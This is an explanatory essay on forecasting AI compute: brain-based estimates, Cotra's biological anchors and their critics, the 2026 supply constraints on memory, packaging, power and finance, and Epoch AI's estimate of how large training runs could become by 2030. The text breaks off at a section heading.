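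Hippke also suggests that future methods could make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware. Results from one board game are weak evidence for that, and the same experiments include evidence against applying it to neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware, and some older machines may not be able to run larger networks at all. If a future AI system needs chips with unusually large memories, older chips won't add to the overhang, however many there are.

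### How much computing does a brain do?

Some forecasters have estimated how much hardware human-level AI needs from how much computing the human brain does. In a well-known 1998 estimate, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points ten times a second. A computer-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gave 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

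Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. The faster graphics cards for home computers now do around 10<sup>14</sup> floating-point operations per second, although these are not the same unit as his instructions. But a home computer with one of these cards can't do everything a person can.

Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. One of his methods counts signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the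 brain's performance, given the right software.

Carlsmith's central estimate equals the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. If it is right, processing speed alone no longer explains why computers can't do everything that people can. But his range is wide, and matching one brain could take anywhere from a hundredth of an H100's speed to that of 100 H100s.

An H100 is also much further behind the brain in memory. Storing even one byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take 100 terabytes, the built-in memory of about 1,250 H100s. A well-designed AI system might need less. But copying a particular brain in detail could take far more computing than matching what it can do.

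The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to produce the software. At Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its first 32 years. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that, and the model still cannot do everything an adult can. Either Carlsmith's figure is too low or current training methods produce much less learning per operation than the brain does.

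### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computation to forecast when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if the developer ran many copies of it.

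Cotra first estimated how much training compute would be required with 2020 methods. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* gives the medians and weights.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain's speed, with quick feedback | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
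| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | All computing by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra's lifetime figure is far above the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the earlier calculation, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For evolution, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

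The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume a model that does about as much computing as a brain while it processes the same amount of information. The training compute is then

training compute = *F* × *N* × *H*

where *F* is the number of operations per subjective second, *N* is the number of training examples and *H* is the number of subjective seconds in each example. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, data and performance, give *N* from the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

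Cotra called *H* the effective horizon length. It measures how much information the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. To answer a true-or-false question about a sentence, a model needs to process only that sentence, but judging a business plan could take months. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and said the horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty.

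The second step was to forecast what developers could afford. Cotra assumed that after 2025

- the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP
- better methods would halve the required compute every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

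With 2.5 years for the last item, these trends multiply to

2<sup>1/2.5</sup> × 2<sup>1/2</sup> × 2<sup>1/2.5</sup> ≈ 2.5

so effective compute grows about 2.5 times per year. Suppose a developer in 2025 can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations, measured in 2020 methods. The medium-horizon anchor requires 300 million times more, which at this rate takes about 22 years and gives a date around 2047. The limits on prices and spending would push it later.

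Cotra did this calculation for the whole range of requirements. According to Epoch AI, the resulting probabilities of transformative AI were about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that AI might only need to automate most AI research, rather than nearly all remote work, because it could then help develop the remaining capabilities.

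### What the forecast got wrong

No date has yet proved Cotra wrong, since a 2050 median allows for decades more without transformative AI. But data since 2020 make it possible to check her inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses a comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecasts against Epoch AI's figures. Effective compute had grown 10.7 times per year, while Cotra and a later model by Tom Davidson had expected about 3.6. (The rate of 2.5 above is lower because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025.)

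Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Most of her error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch AI put at about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on a study that measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. That requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Alexander argues that progress was faster on the broad goal, because by 2020 researchers had already found the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while leading models still had plenty of room to improve.

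An error in the growth rate can matter more than a large error in the estimated requirement. The table applies both growth rates to the earlier example, without Cotra's limits on prices and spending.

| Required operations | Wait at 2.5 times per year | Wait at 10.7 times per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>32</sup> (short horizon) | 15 years | 6 years |
| 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> (medium horizon) | 22 years | 8 years |
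| 10<sup>37</sup> (long horizon) | 28 years | 11 years |

The faster rate gives an earlier date with a requirement 100,000 times larger than the smallest one than the slower rate gives with the smallest. Alexander likewise reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast. But the faster rate can't continue indefinitely, because much of it comes from spending that grows far faster than the economy.

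When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound, since 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect. This is weak support, because those expectations could also be wrong and probably rest on the same growth trends. Opinion also varies more than Alexander suggests. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI academics in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI.

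### Can a compute threshold predict a discovery?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that facts about the brain don't constrain when people will learn to build AI. Evolution works very differently from engineering, and a new method could need so much less compute that the old calculation would no longer apply. Measuring the power of a bird's wings in 1850 would likewise not have predicted the year of the first airplane.

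Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find something better. He gave few dates, although Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan a not entirely serious bet on 2030 at even odds.

One reply is that Cotra's question was narrower than Yudkowsky's. She asked when developers could afford a particular brute-force route, and Epoch AI describes the answer as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date. A better method would bring the date forward without contradicting that bound. This is a fair defense of her calculation, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AI must wait until the compute is available. She also modeled better methods only as a steady fall in the compute required, so her forecast could not represent the sudden change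 Yudkowsky had in mind.

The other reply is that no such change has happened. Alexander judges that AI has continued to improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute and refine their methods. The biggest departure came around 2024, when models began to do much more computing while answering a question, but he doesn't consider that a new paradigm. On this point Cotra has been closer to right than Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that her date was too late required only a new method or faster progress with the old one, and progress with the old one has been faster than she assumed.

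A third critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, objected that Cotra's model depended on Moore's law, the long trend of packing more transistors onto each chip. If computing gets cheaper forever, even a compute requirement as large as evolution's eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that chip prices have so far fallen about as Cotra expected. Her upper bound still depends on supply, because even the brute-force route will take longer than she calculated if factories and power plants can't deliver the compute developers are willing to pay for.

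## What limits the supply of AI computing capacity now?

The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold per year, which is slower than in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a gap between products. Nvidia, the largest supplier, had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

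In Epoch AI's sales table, chips from Nvidia and Google total about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later. Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 account for 86 percent of the increase. Sixfold growth is much harder to achieve from today's larger base.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth at 3.3 times per year since 2022. The two figures seem to measure different things, because Epoch AI described the earlier one as growth in total capacity and the later one as growth in new capacity. But according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the earlier figure also came from a trend in quarterly sales. The main difference is probably the period. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 gives a yearly average of

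(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 3.3

so the earlier figure includes the 2023 surge and the later one leaves it out.

Total capacity takes time to reflect a slowdown in sales. The table shows this, in arbitrary units, for an industry that starts with no chips in 2022 and never retires any.

| Year | Added during the year | Total at the end of the year | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | |
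| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 times |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7 times |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6 times |

Growth in capacity additions slows to 2.5 times per year in 2024, and growth in total capacity then approaches the same rate. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times, which fits this pattern.

Capacity is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also reports that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest sites are therefore growing faster than the industry as a whole.

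### Processor dies and the machines that print them

Chip production depends on lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML builds a few dozen of these machines a year and sells them to memory makers as well as to TSMC, so its output limits how fast the industry can add memory and processor factories.

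Processor dies don't seem to limit AI chip production at present. In March 2026, Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had been the main limits in 2025. It inferred this from AI chip designers' small share of advanced dies, about 12 percent. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* defines advanced dies as those from TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometer production lines.

HBM and CoWoS packaging exist largely for AI chips, so AI chip designers would use most of the supply even if the factories had capacity to spare. Their high share therefore doesn't prove that either is scarce. Evidence that customers were waiting for packaging and memory is more convincing. AI companies can also afford to outbid phone and laptop makers for dies. Dies are only 13 to 14 percent of what the designers spend on chip components, so doubling their price would raise that spending by about a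 seventh.

The spare supply of dies could disappear within a few years. If AI's use of advanced dies doubled every year and total production stayed the same, AI would use 24 percent of production in 2026, 48 percent in 2027 and 96 percent in 2028. But production is growing, and part of the growth in compute comes from better chips. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. The shortage would therefore probably come later than 2028, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so TSMC has to decide on it well before the shortage begins.

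### Packaging is catching up

Advanced packaging ran short first, and Epoch AI identifies it as the major bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging, connects the die to its memory through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the two.

TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity quickly. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites figures from the market research firm TrendForce, which expects TSMC to reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. TrendForce also expects the shortfall to narrow from about 20 percent early that year to about 10 percent at the end. If this continued at the same pace, packaging supply would catch up with demand during 2027. Larger chips could delay this, because a design with more memory stacks needs a larger interposer,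 so each wafer yields fewer chips.

The waiting time for AI chips did not fall as packaging improved. TechSoda attributes this to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which became scarcer than packaging in the first half of 2026.

### Memory is the tightest part of the chip

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make about 90 percent of the world's memory, according to Infobae's *Me parece genial que la gente experimente en casa* (2026). They make HBM from DRAM, the memory that phones and computers use to run programs. Makers of AI chips and laptops therefore compete for the output of the same factories.

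Each bit of HBM displaces about three bits of ordinary memory. An HBM die takes up more silicon per bit because it needs room for the vertical wires that connect the stack and for circuits that send data over more than a thousand connections at once. The manufacturer also loses good silicon during stacking, since one faulty die can ruin a whole stack. Suppose HBM needs 2.3 times as much silicon per bit, and each of the 12 dies in a stack has a 98 percent chance of surviving. Then 0.98<sup>12</sup>, or 78 percent, of the stacks work, and the silicon needed per working bit is

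2.3 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.9

times that of ordinary memory. These inputs are illustrative, but Micron has given a ratio of about three for a recent generation of HBM. At that ratio, an AI chip with eight 24-gigabyte stacks displaces 576 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 36 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

HBM also makes up a growing share of chip component costs. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52 to 63 percent of chip designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that designers' spending on HBM grew from roughly $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. At the late-2025 share, a 50 percent rise in HBM prices would add nearly a third to the cost of a chip's components.

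AI companies are getting part of their memory by drawing supply away from buyers outside AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that DRAM prices had risen perhaps five to seven times, though he didn't know the exact figure. Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026) also reports that the research firm IDC expected computer shipments to fall 11.3 percent in 2026 and the average computer to cost 17 percent more. In December 2025 Micron decided to stop selling its Crucial brand of memory to consumers.

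Altman has defended this reallocation, arguing that scarce memory does more good in a shared data center that runs all the time than in a personal computer that uses it 5 percent of the time. He gave no source for the 5 percent figure. His argument applies mainly to new production, because memory in computers people already own can't easily be moved to a data center.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. Intel expects it to last at least into 2027, and IDC expects no relief before the end of that year. SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. The company knows its own factories and orders better than any outside forecaster, but it also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. New memory factories take years to reach full production, so relief much before 2028 would probably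 have to come from weaker demand.

Estimates of the size of the shortage also conflict. According to Counterpoint Research, output would have to grow 12 percent a year in 2026 and 2027 to close the gap, but current plans provide only 7.5 percent. After two years at those rates, the industry would be producing

1.075² ÷ 1.12² ≈ 0.92

or 92 percent of what it needs. Nikkei Asia estimates that the main manufacturers will be able to meet only 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027. The estimates may define demand differently. A company that wants a certain amount of memory at last year's price may want much less at five times the price, and some orders may duplicate others.

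The price of ordinary DRAM was still rising late in the year. In September, TrendForce projected that contract prices would increase another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Micron, which has committed more than 75 percent of its fiscal 2027 shipments, told investors it could not yet see when supply and demand would balance.

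### Servers and the links between chips

Finished AI chips go into servers, which manufacturers assemble into racks the size of a wardrobe. A modern rack can hold 72 AI chips along with ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling pipes and thousands of cables. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this assembly. One missing part, even a cheap one, can delay millions of dollars' worth of chips.

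Altman says that at various times OpenAI has run short of memory, rack assembly, data center space or "some random component". Optical parts, which convert electrical signals to light so that data can travel quickly between racks, may also be in short supply. Coherent, an American supplier, told investors that it had sold almost all of its 2027 output and that customers were already booking output for 2028.

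Servers also need ordinary memory and storage, so the memory shortage affects them twice. Omdia, another research firm, found that AI construction had pushed up memory costs for consumer products about fivefold and storage costs about threefold since early 2025. This is a reason to expect rack production to stay limited while memory is scarce, even if assembly plants expand.

### Electricity and grid connections

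Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. The estimate multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. If the right multiplier is two, the total falls to 24 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower figure of just over 10 GW, which probably counts only the chips. Actual consumption is lower than 30 GW because the chips don't all run at full load at once.

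New chips quickly add to the demand for power. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At about 2,000 watts each, including the equipment around them, they would need 1.6 GW.

A data center can wait years for electricity even if it is near a power plant. Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator has to check whether existing lines and transformers can carry the load, and the network company often has to build new ones. In Britain, the queue of customers waiting to draw power from the grid grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator Ofgem. The country's peak demand is under 50 GW, so most of the queued capacity can't be for data centers and factories that will open soon.

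Queues for grid connections grow partly because holding a place costs developers little. A developer who wants one 500 MW data center may apply in four places and build wherever the connection comes first, which adds 2 GW to the queue for 0.5 GW of real demand. These duplicate applications also delay other projects, because the grid operator has to study each one. So a long queue is good evidence that connections are slow, but it doesn't reliably show how much power AI companies will use.

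TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* reports a Bloomberg estimate that between a third and half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would open late or not at all. Developers had planned 12 to 16 GW, but only 5 GW (31 to 42 percent) was under construction. OpenAI's Stargate project in Texas had also reportedly fallen behind schedule.

### Is power the binding limit?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made one of the best-known arguments that power is the binding limit. In October 2025, he said that Microsoft might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. Tunguz, a technology investor, includes the remark in a list of quotes about shortages.

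People who regard power as a solvable cost point out that electricity costs little compared with the chips. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year when spread over five years. If it ran at full power all year, it would use 9.6 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $580 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by only about 8 percent.

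Waiting costs far more. If the site stood idle for a year, its owners would lose $7 billion worth of the equipment's useful life, as much as they would pay for 12 years of electricity. They could pay several times the normal price for power and still save money if it let them open a year earlier. To avoid waiting, some large AI projects plan to build their own generators, and xAI ran its first Colossus site partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for grid power.

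But a solution for one site may not work for the whole industry. xAI could rent turbines because other companies were not using them. When every developer wants turbines and transformers, manufacturers have to expand, and building factories takes time even when prices rise. TechRadar also notes that Western countries are trying to rely less on cheaper Chinese equipment while American factories struggle to increase production quickly enough. Spending more can solve this over several years, but it can help much less with sites due to open next year.

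The reported US delays are limited evidence that power is holding back capacity, because TechRadar also lists chip shortages and local opposition as causes, and Bloomberg's estimate doesn't separate the causes. In February 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likewise named power, land and supply chains as constraints on the company.

Memory prices rose several times over, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival, was still saying that demand exceeded supply. If most of the industry had chips that it couldn't plug in, companies would buy fewer chips, and memory prices should fall. Chips, and HBM in particular, therefore seem to have limited the industry's total supply for much of 2026, while power limited many individual sites. The balance could shift if memory production grows faster than the grid.

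### Construction labor and finance

Building a data center takes many electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four to five years, so the people who will wire the sites opening in 2027 are mostly in the trade already. A developer can attract them with higher pay and travel allowances, but those workers then leave other projects. A labor shortage is therefore easier to solve at a single urgent site than across the whole country, and a large increase in new apprentices would ease the national shortage only around 2030.

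Supply also depends on whether companies can finance the equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter earnings. This includes warehouses and other assets, so not all of it is for AI.

These companies have paid for most of the expansion from their own earnings, but that is becoming harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment. A company that spends more than this must use savings, borrow or sell shares. The largest companies can do this for years, but their spending can no longer grow much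 faster than their earnings unless investors accept it.

Smaller companies face this limit on financing sooner. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had a quarterly net loss of $709 million, and the net debt of IREN, a similar company, rose to $4.43 billion. Duprey writes that investors doubt whether such companies can finance their contracts profitably. If lenders withdraw, a company may be unable to build even if it has customers, chips and a grid connection.

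Chipmakers have begun to help their customers pay. Nvidia expects AI laboratories that it supports with its own balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year. The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom* describes a deal in which OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use 6 GW over five years and received an option to buy a large block of AMD shares almost for free. These arrangements let customers order sooner, but if an AI laboratory can't pay, its supplier loses both a sale and an investment. *Heroes have flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman maintains people still trust Nvidia's guarantees.

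### Why announced capacity overstates what companies will build

An announced project may be anything from a finished building to a plan without land, power or financing. Developers have reason to announce early because a large project attracts lenders and may persuade a utility to plan for it. The AI laboratory that will use a site, the cloud company that will own it and the chipmaker that will supply it may also each include its capacity in their announced totals.

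Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to substantial deployments of Nvidia equipment through 2030, which Duprey puts at about 12 GW. The 6 GW from AMD brings the total to about 18 GW, more than half the power that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, building that capacity would take about $570 billion. OpenAI also plans to use chips of its own design and, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, to buy chips from Google.

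Altman himself warned about the result on November 16, 2026, at Silicon Valley & the World, a Semafor event in San Francisco. He said that many chipmakers were talking to their own suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". He added that underlying demand for data centers remained solid and that OpenAI did not need to buy every supplier's full output. According to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese financial news report with a longer version of his remarks, he said the problem was new. When the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips, he explained, that supplier could ask its customers what they needed and plan accordingly.

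Suppose an AI company needs 10 GW of chips next year, and three chipmakers each expect to supply 6 GW of them. Together, the chipmakers ask memory makers for enough HBM for 18 GW. If the memory makers can supply enough for only 10 GW, they will calculate that they can meet 56 percent of demand, even though they can meet all of the AI company's needs. Such double counting could explain part of the gap between the 60 percent and 92 percent estimates for memory.

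Altman had reportedly made the same point a few days earlier, telling Samsung managers that AI companies' demand for memory was partly double-counted (Dobler, 2026, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*). OpenAI buys a lot of memory and would benefit if Samsung lowered its prices, so he had an interest in giving this warning. The warning is also somewhat at odds with his complaint that the world has built too little memory capacity, because a memory maker that believed it would have a reason to build less.

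Double counting can't explain the whole shortage, because buyers have actually paid several times the old price for memory, while a customer who cancels a duplicate order pays nothing for it. Micron's commitments for 2027 are also stronger evidence of demand than a chipmaker's expectations, although they are only as reliable as the finances of the customers behind them. The evidence fits a real shortage that some suppliers are overestimating.

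By mid-November, investors had begun to worry about a surplus of chips, which The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* named as their main fear. Nvidia's shares had fallen almost 29 percent in a month. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares AI chips to airliners, which cost little to run once bought. Owners will accept almost any price rather than leave them idle, so even a slight surplus can make rental prices collapse.

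A collapse in demand would make computing cheaper for a while, but it could also slow later growth. Companies that had borrowed to buy chips would struggle to repay their loans, and lenders would demand higher interest on new projects. Memory makers have been through similar cycles before, which gives them a reason to expand cautiously even when they can sell everything they make. If they hold back because they fear current orders are inflated, and the demand turns out to be real, the shortage will last longer.

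## How large could a single training run become by 2030?

Four quantities determine how much compute a training run uses:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain on average. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for each other. A developer that runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent utilization gets

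100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>

operations, about 70 percent of what xAI used for Grok 4. Forty percent is realistic. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed, those chips would have done 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the run used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so utilization was 38 percent.

The same formula gives the number of chips that a larger run needs. For 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 180 days at 40 percent utilization, it is

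2 × 10<sup>29</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 15,552,000) ≈ 32 million

H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million sold worldwide through the end of 2025. Training at 8-bit precision would halve the requirement to 16 million.

### The 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute had been growing about fourfold per year, and six more years at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and GPT-4's compute exceeded that of GPT-2, from 2019, by a similar factor. Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, training data or communication delays would end the trend before 2030.

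| Constraint | Supply assumed for 2030 | Available for one run | Largest run (operations) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 30 GW for AI in US data centers | About 26%, or 8 GW (range 2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | How fast utilities expand |
| Chips | Production growing 30 to 100% a year | About 26% of the stock, or 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 to 400 million) | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | Packaging and HBM |
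| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | All of it | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | Value of images and video |
| Latency | Communication speeds of current networks | Does not depend on share | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> | How large batches can get |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which needed 27 MW for its training chips and their supporting equipment. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW with the same equipment. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the requirement 24-fold, to about 6 GW.

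Epoch AI estimated that a single training run could use 8 GW of power by 2030. It assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15 percent a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW, and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The developer with the largest share might control a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into one run. The estimate is very sensitive to total growth because AI gets only the capacity left over from other uses. If capacity grew 20 percent a year, the total would reach about 120 GW and AI's portion would double to 60 GW.

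A single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 GW, so a developer would have to spread an 8 GW run over several sites. Distance is a minor problem. Even if an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber connected the sites, they could exchange results in about 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million exchanges in 300 days. The links would also have to carry enormous amounts of data, but adding fiber costs little compared with the chips.

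Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited chip production. Epoch AI expected the supply of both to grow quickly, though they were scarce again in 2026. Its median estimate was that one run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. It estimated that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would need almost 20 million, fewer than the 32 million given above. A run lasting about 290 days, or one done mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, would explain the difference.

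In the central estimates, power therefore limits training runs before chip supply does. If 6 GW supports 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 8 GW supports about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>, a third of what the median chip supply allows. But power may be easier to expand than chip supply. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, and a gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build. Epoch AI estimated that generating the electricity would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips in 2030. Spending more would help less with transmission lines, which typically take ten years to complete.

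Data works differently because developers can copy it, so one company's use leaves just as much for the others. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to a widely used scaling law known as Chinchilla, a model makes the best use of its compute when it has about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so with *N* parameters and *D* tokens,

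training compute = 6 × *N* × *D* = 0.3 × *D*<sup>2</sup>

A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations therefore calls for about 820 trillion tokens and 41 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text and would grow by half by 2030, to slightly less than the run needs. Images and video could supply the rest, if they are as useful for training as text. Developers can also use models to generate training data. In Epoch AI's rough calculation, this would about double the compute needed, because generating the data takes as much compute as training on it.

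The forecast of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> lies within the ranges for power, chips and data and well below the range for latency. So Epoch AI claimed that such a run is likely feasible, but its low estimate for power would allow a run only a tenth as large.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Adding chips shortens a run only if developers can divide the work without leaving the chips waiting for data. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*<sup>3</sup> operations but moves only about 3*d*<sup>2</sup> numbers into or out of memory, so the chip does about 2*d*/3 operations for each number it moves. That is 2,000 operations when *d* is 3,000 and 200 when *d* is 300. An H100 can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to move one 16-bit number, so with the smaller matrices it would spend most of its time waiting.

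Larger runs force developers to cut the matrices into smaller pieces. Under the 20-token rule, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 100 times as much compute, so training it in the same time takes 100 times as many chips. But the arithmetic needed in each layer to process one batch (the group of examples the model processes between updates) grows only about tenfold, so each chip gets about a tenth as much work at a time.

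Developers reduce the problem by dividing the training examples, the model's layers and individual matrices among chips, all at once. For the language model Falcon-180B, they split the examples 64 ways, the layers eight ways and each matrix eight ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Each kind of division adds traffic between chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations with 2024 chips and methods. The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because Nvidia improved arithmetic speed more than it improved memory and connections.

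A developer can exceed the data-movement limit by accepting more idle time for its chips. If utilization fell from 40 to 20 percent, a 180-day run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would need 64 million H100-equivalents instead of 32 million. The limit therefore doesn't contradict the 2030 forecast, although it is ten times lower, but the run could cost much more than the forecast implies.

### The latency wall

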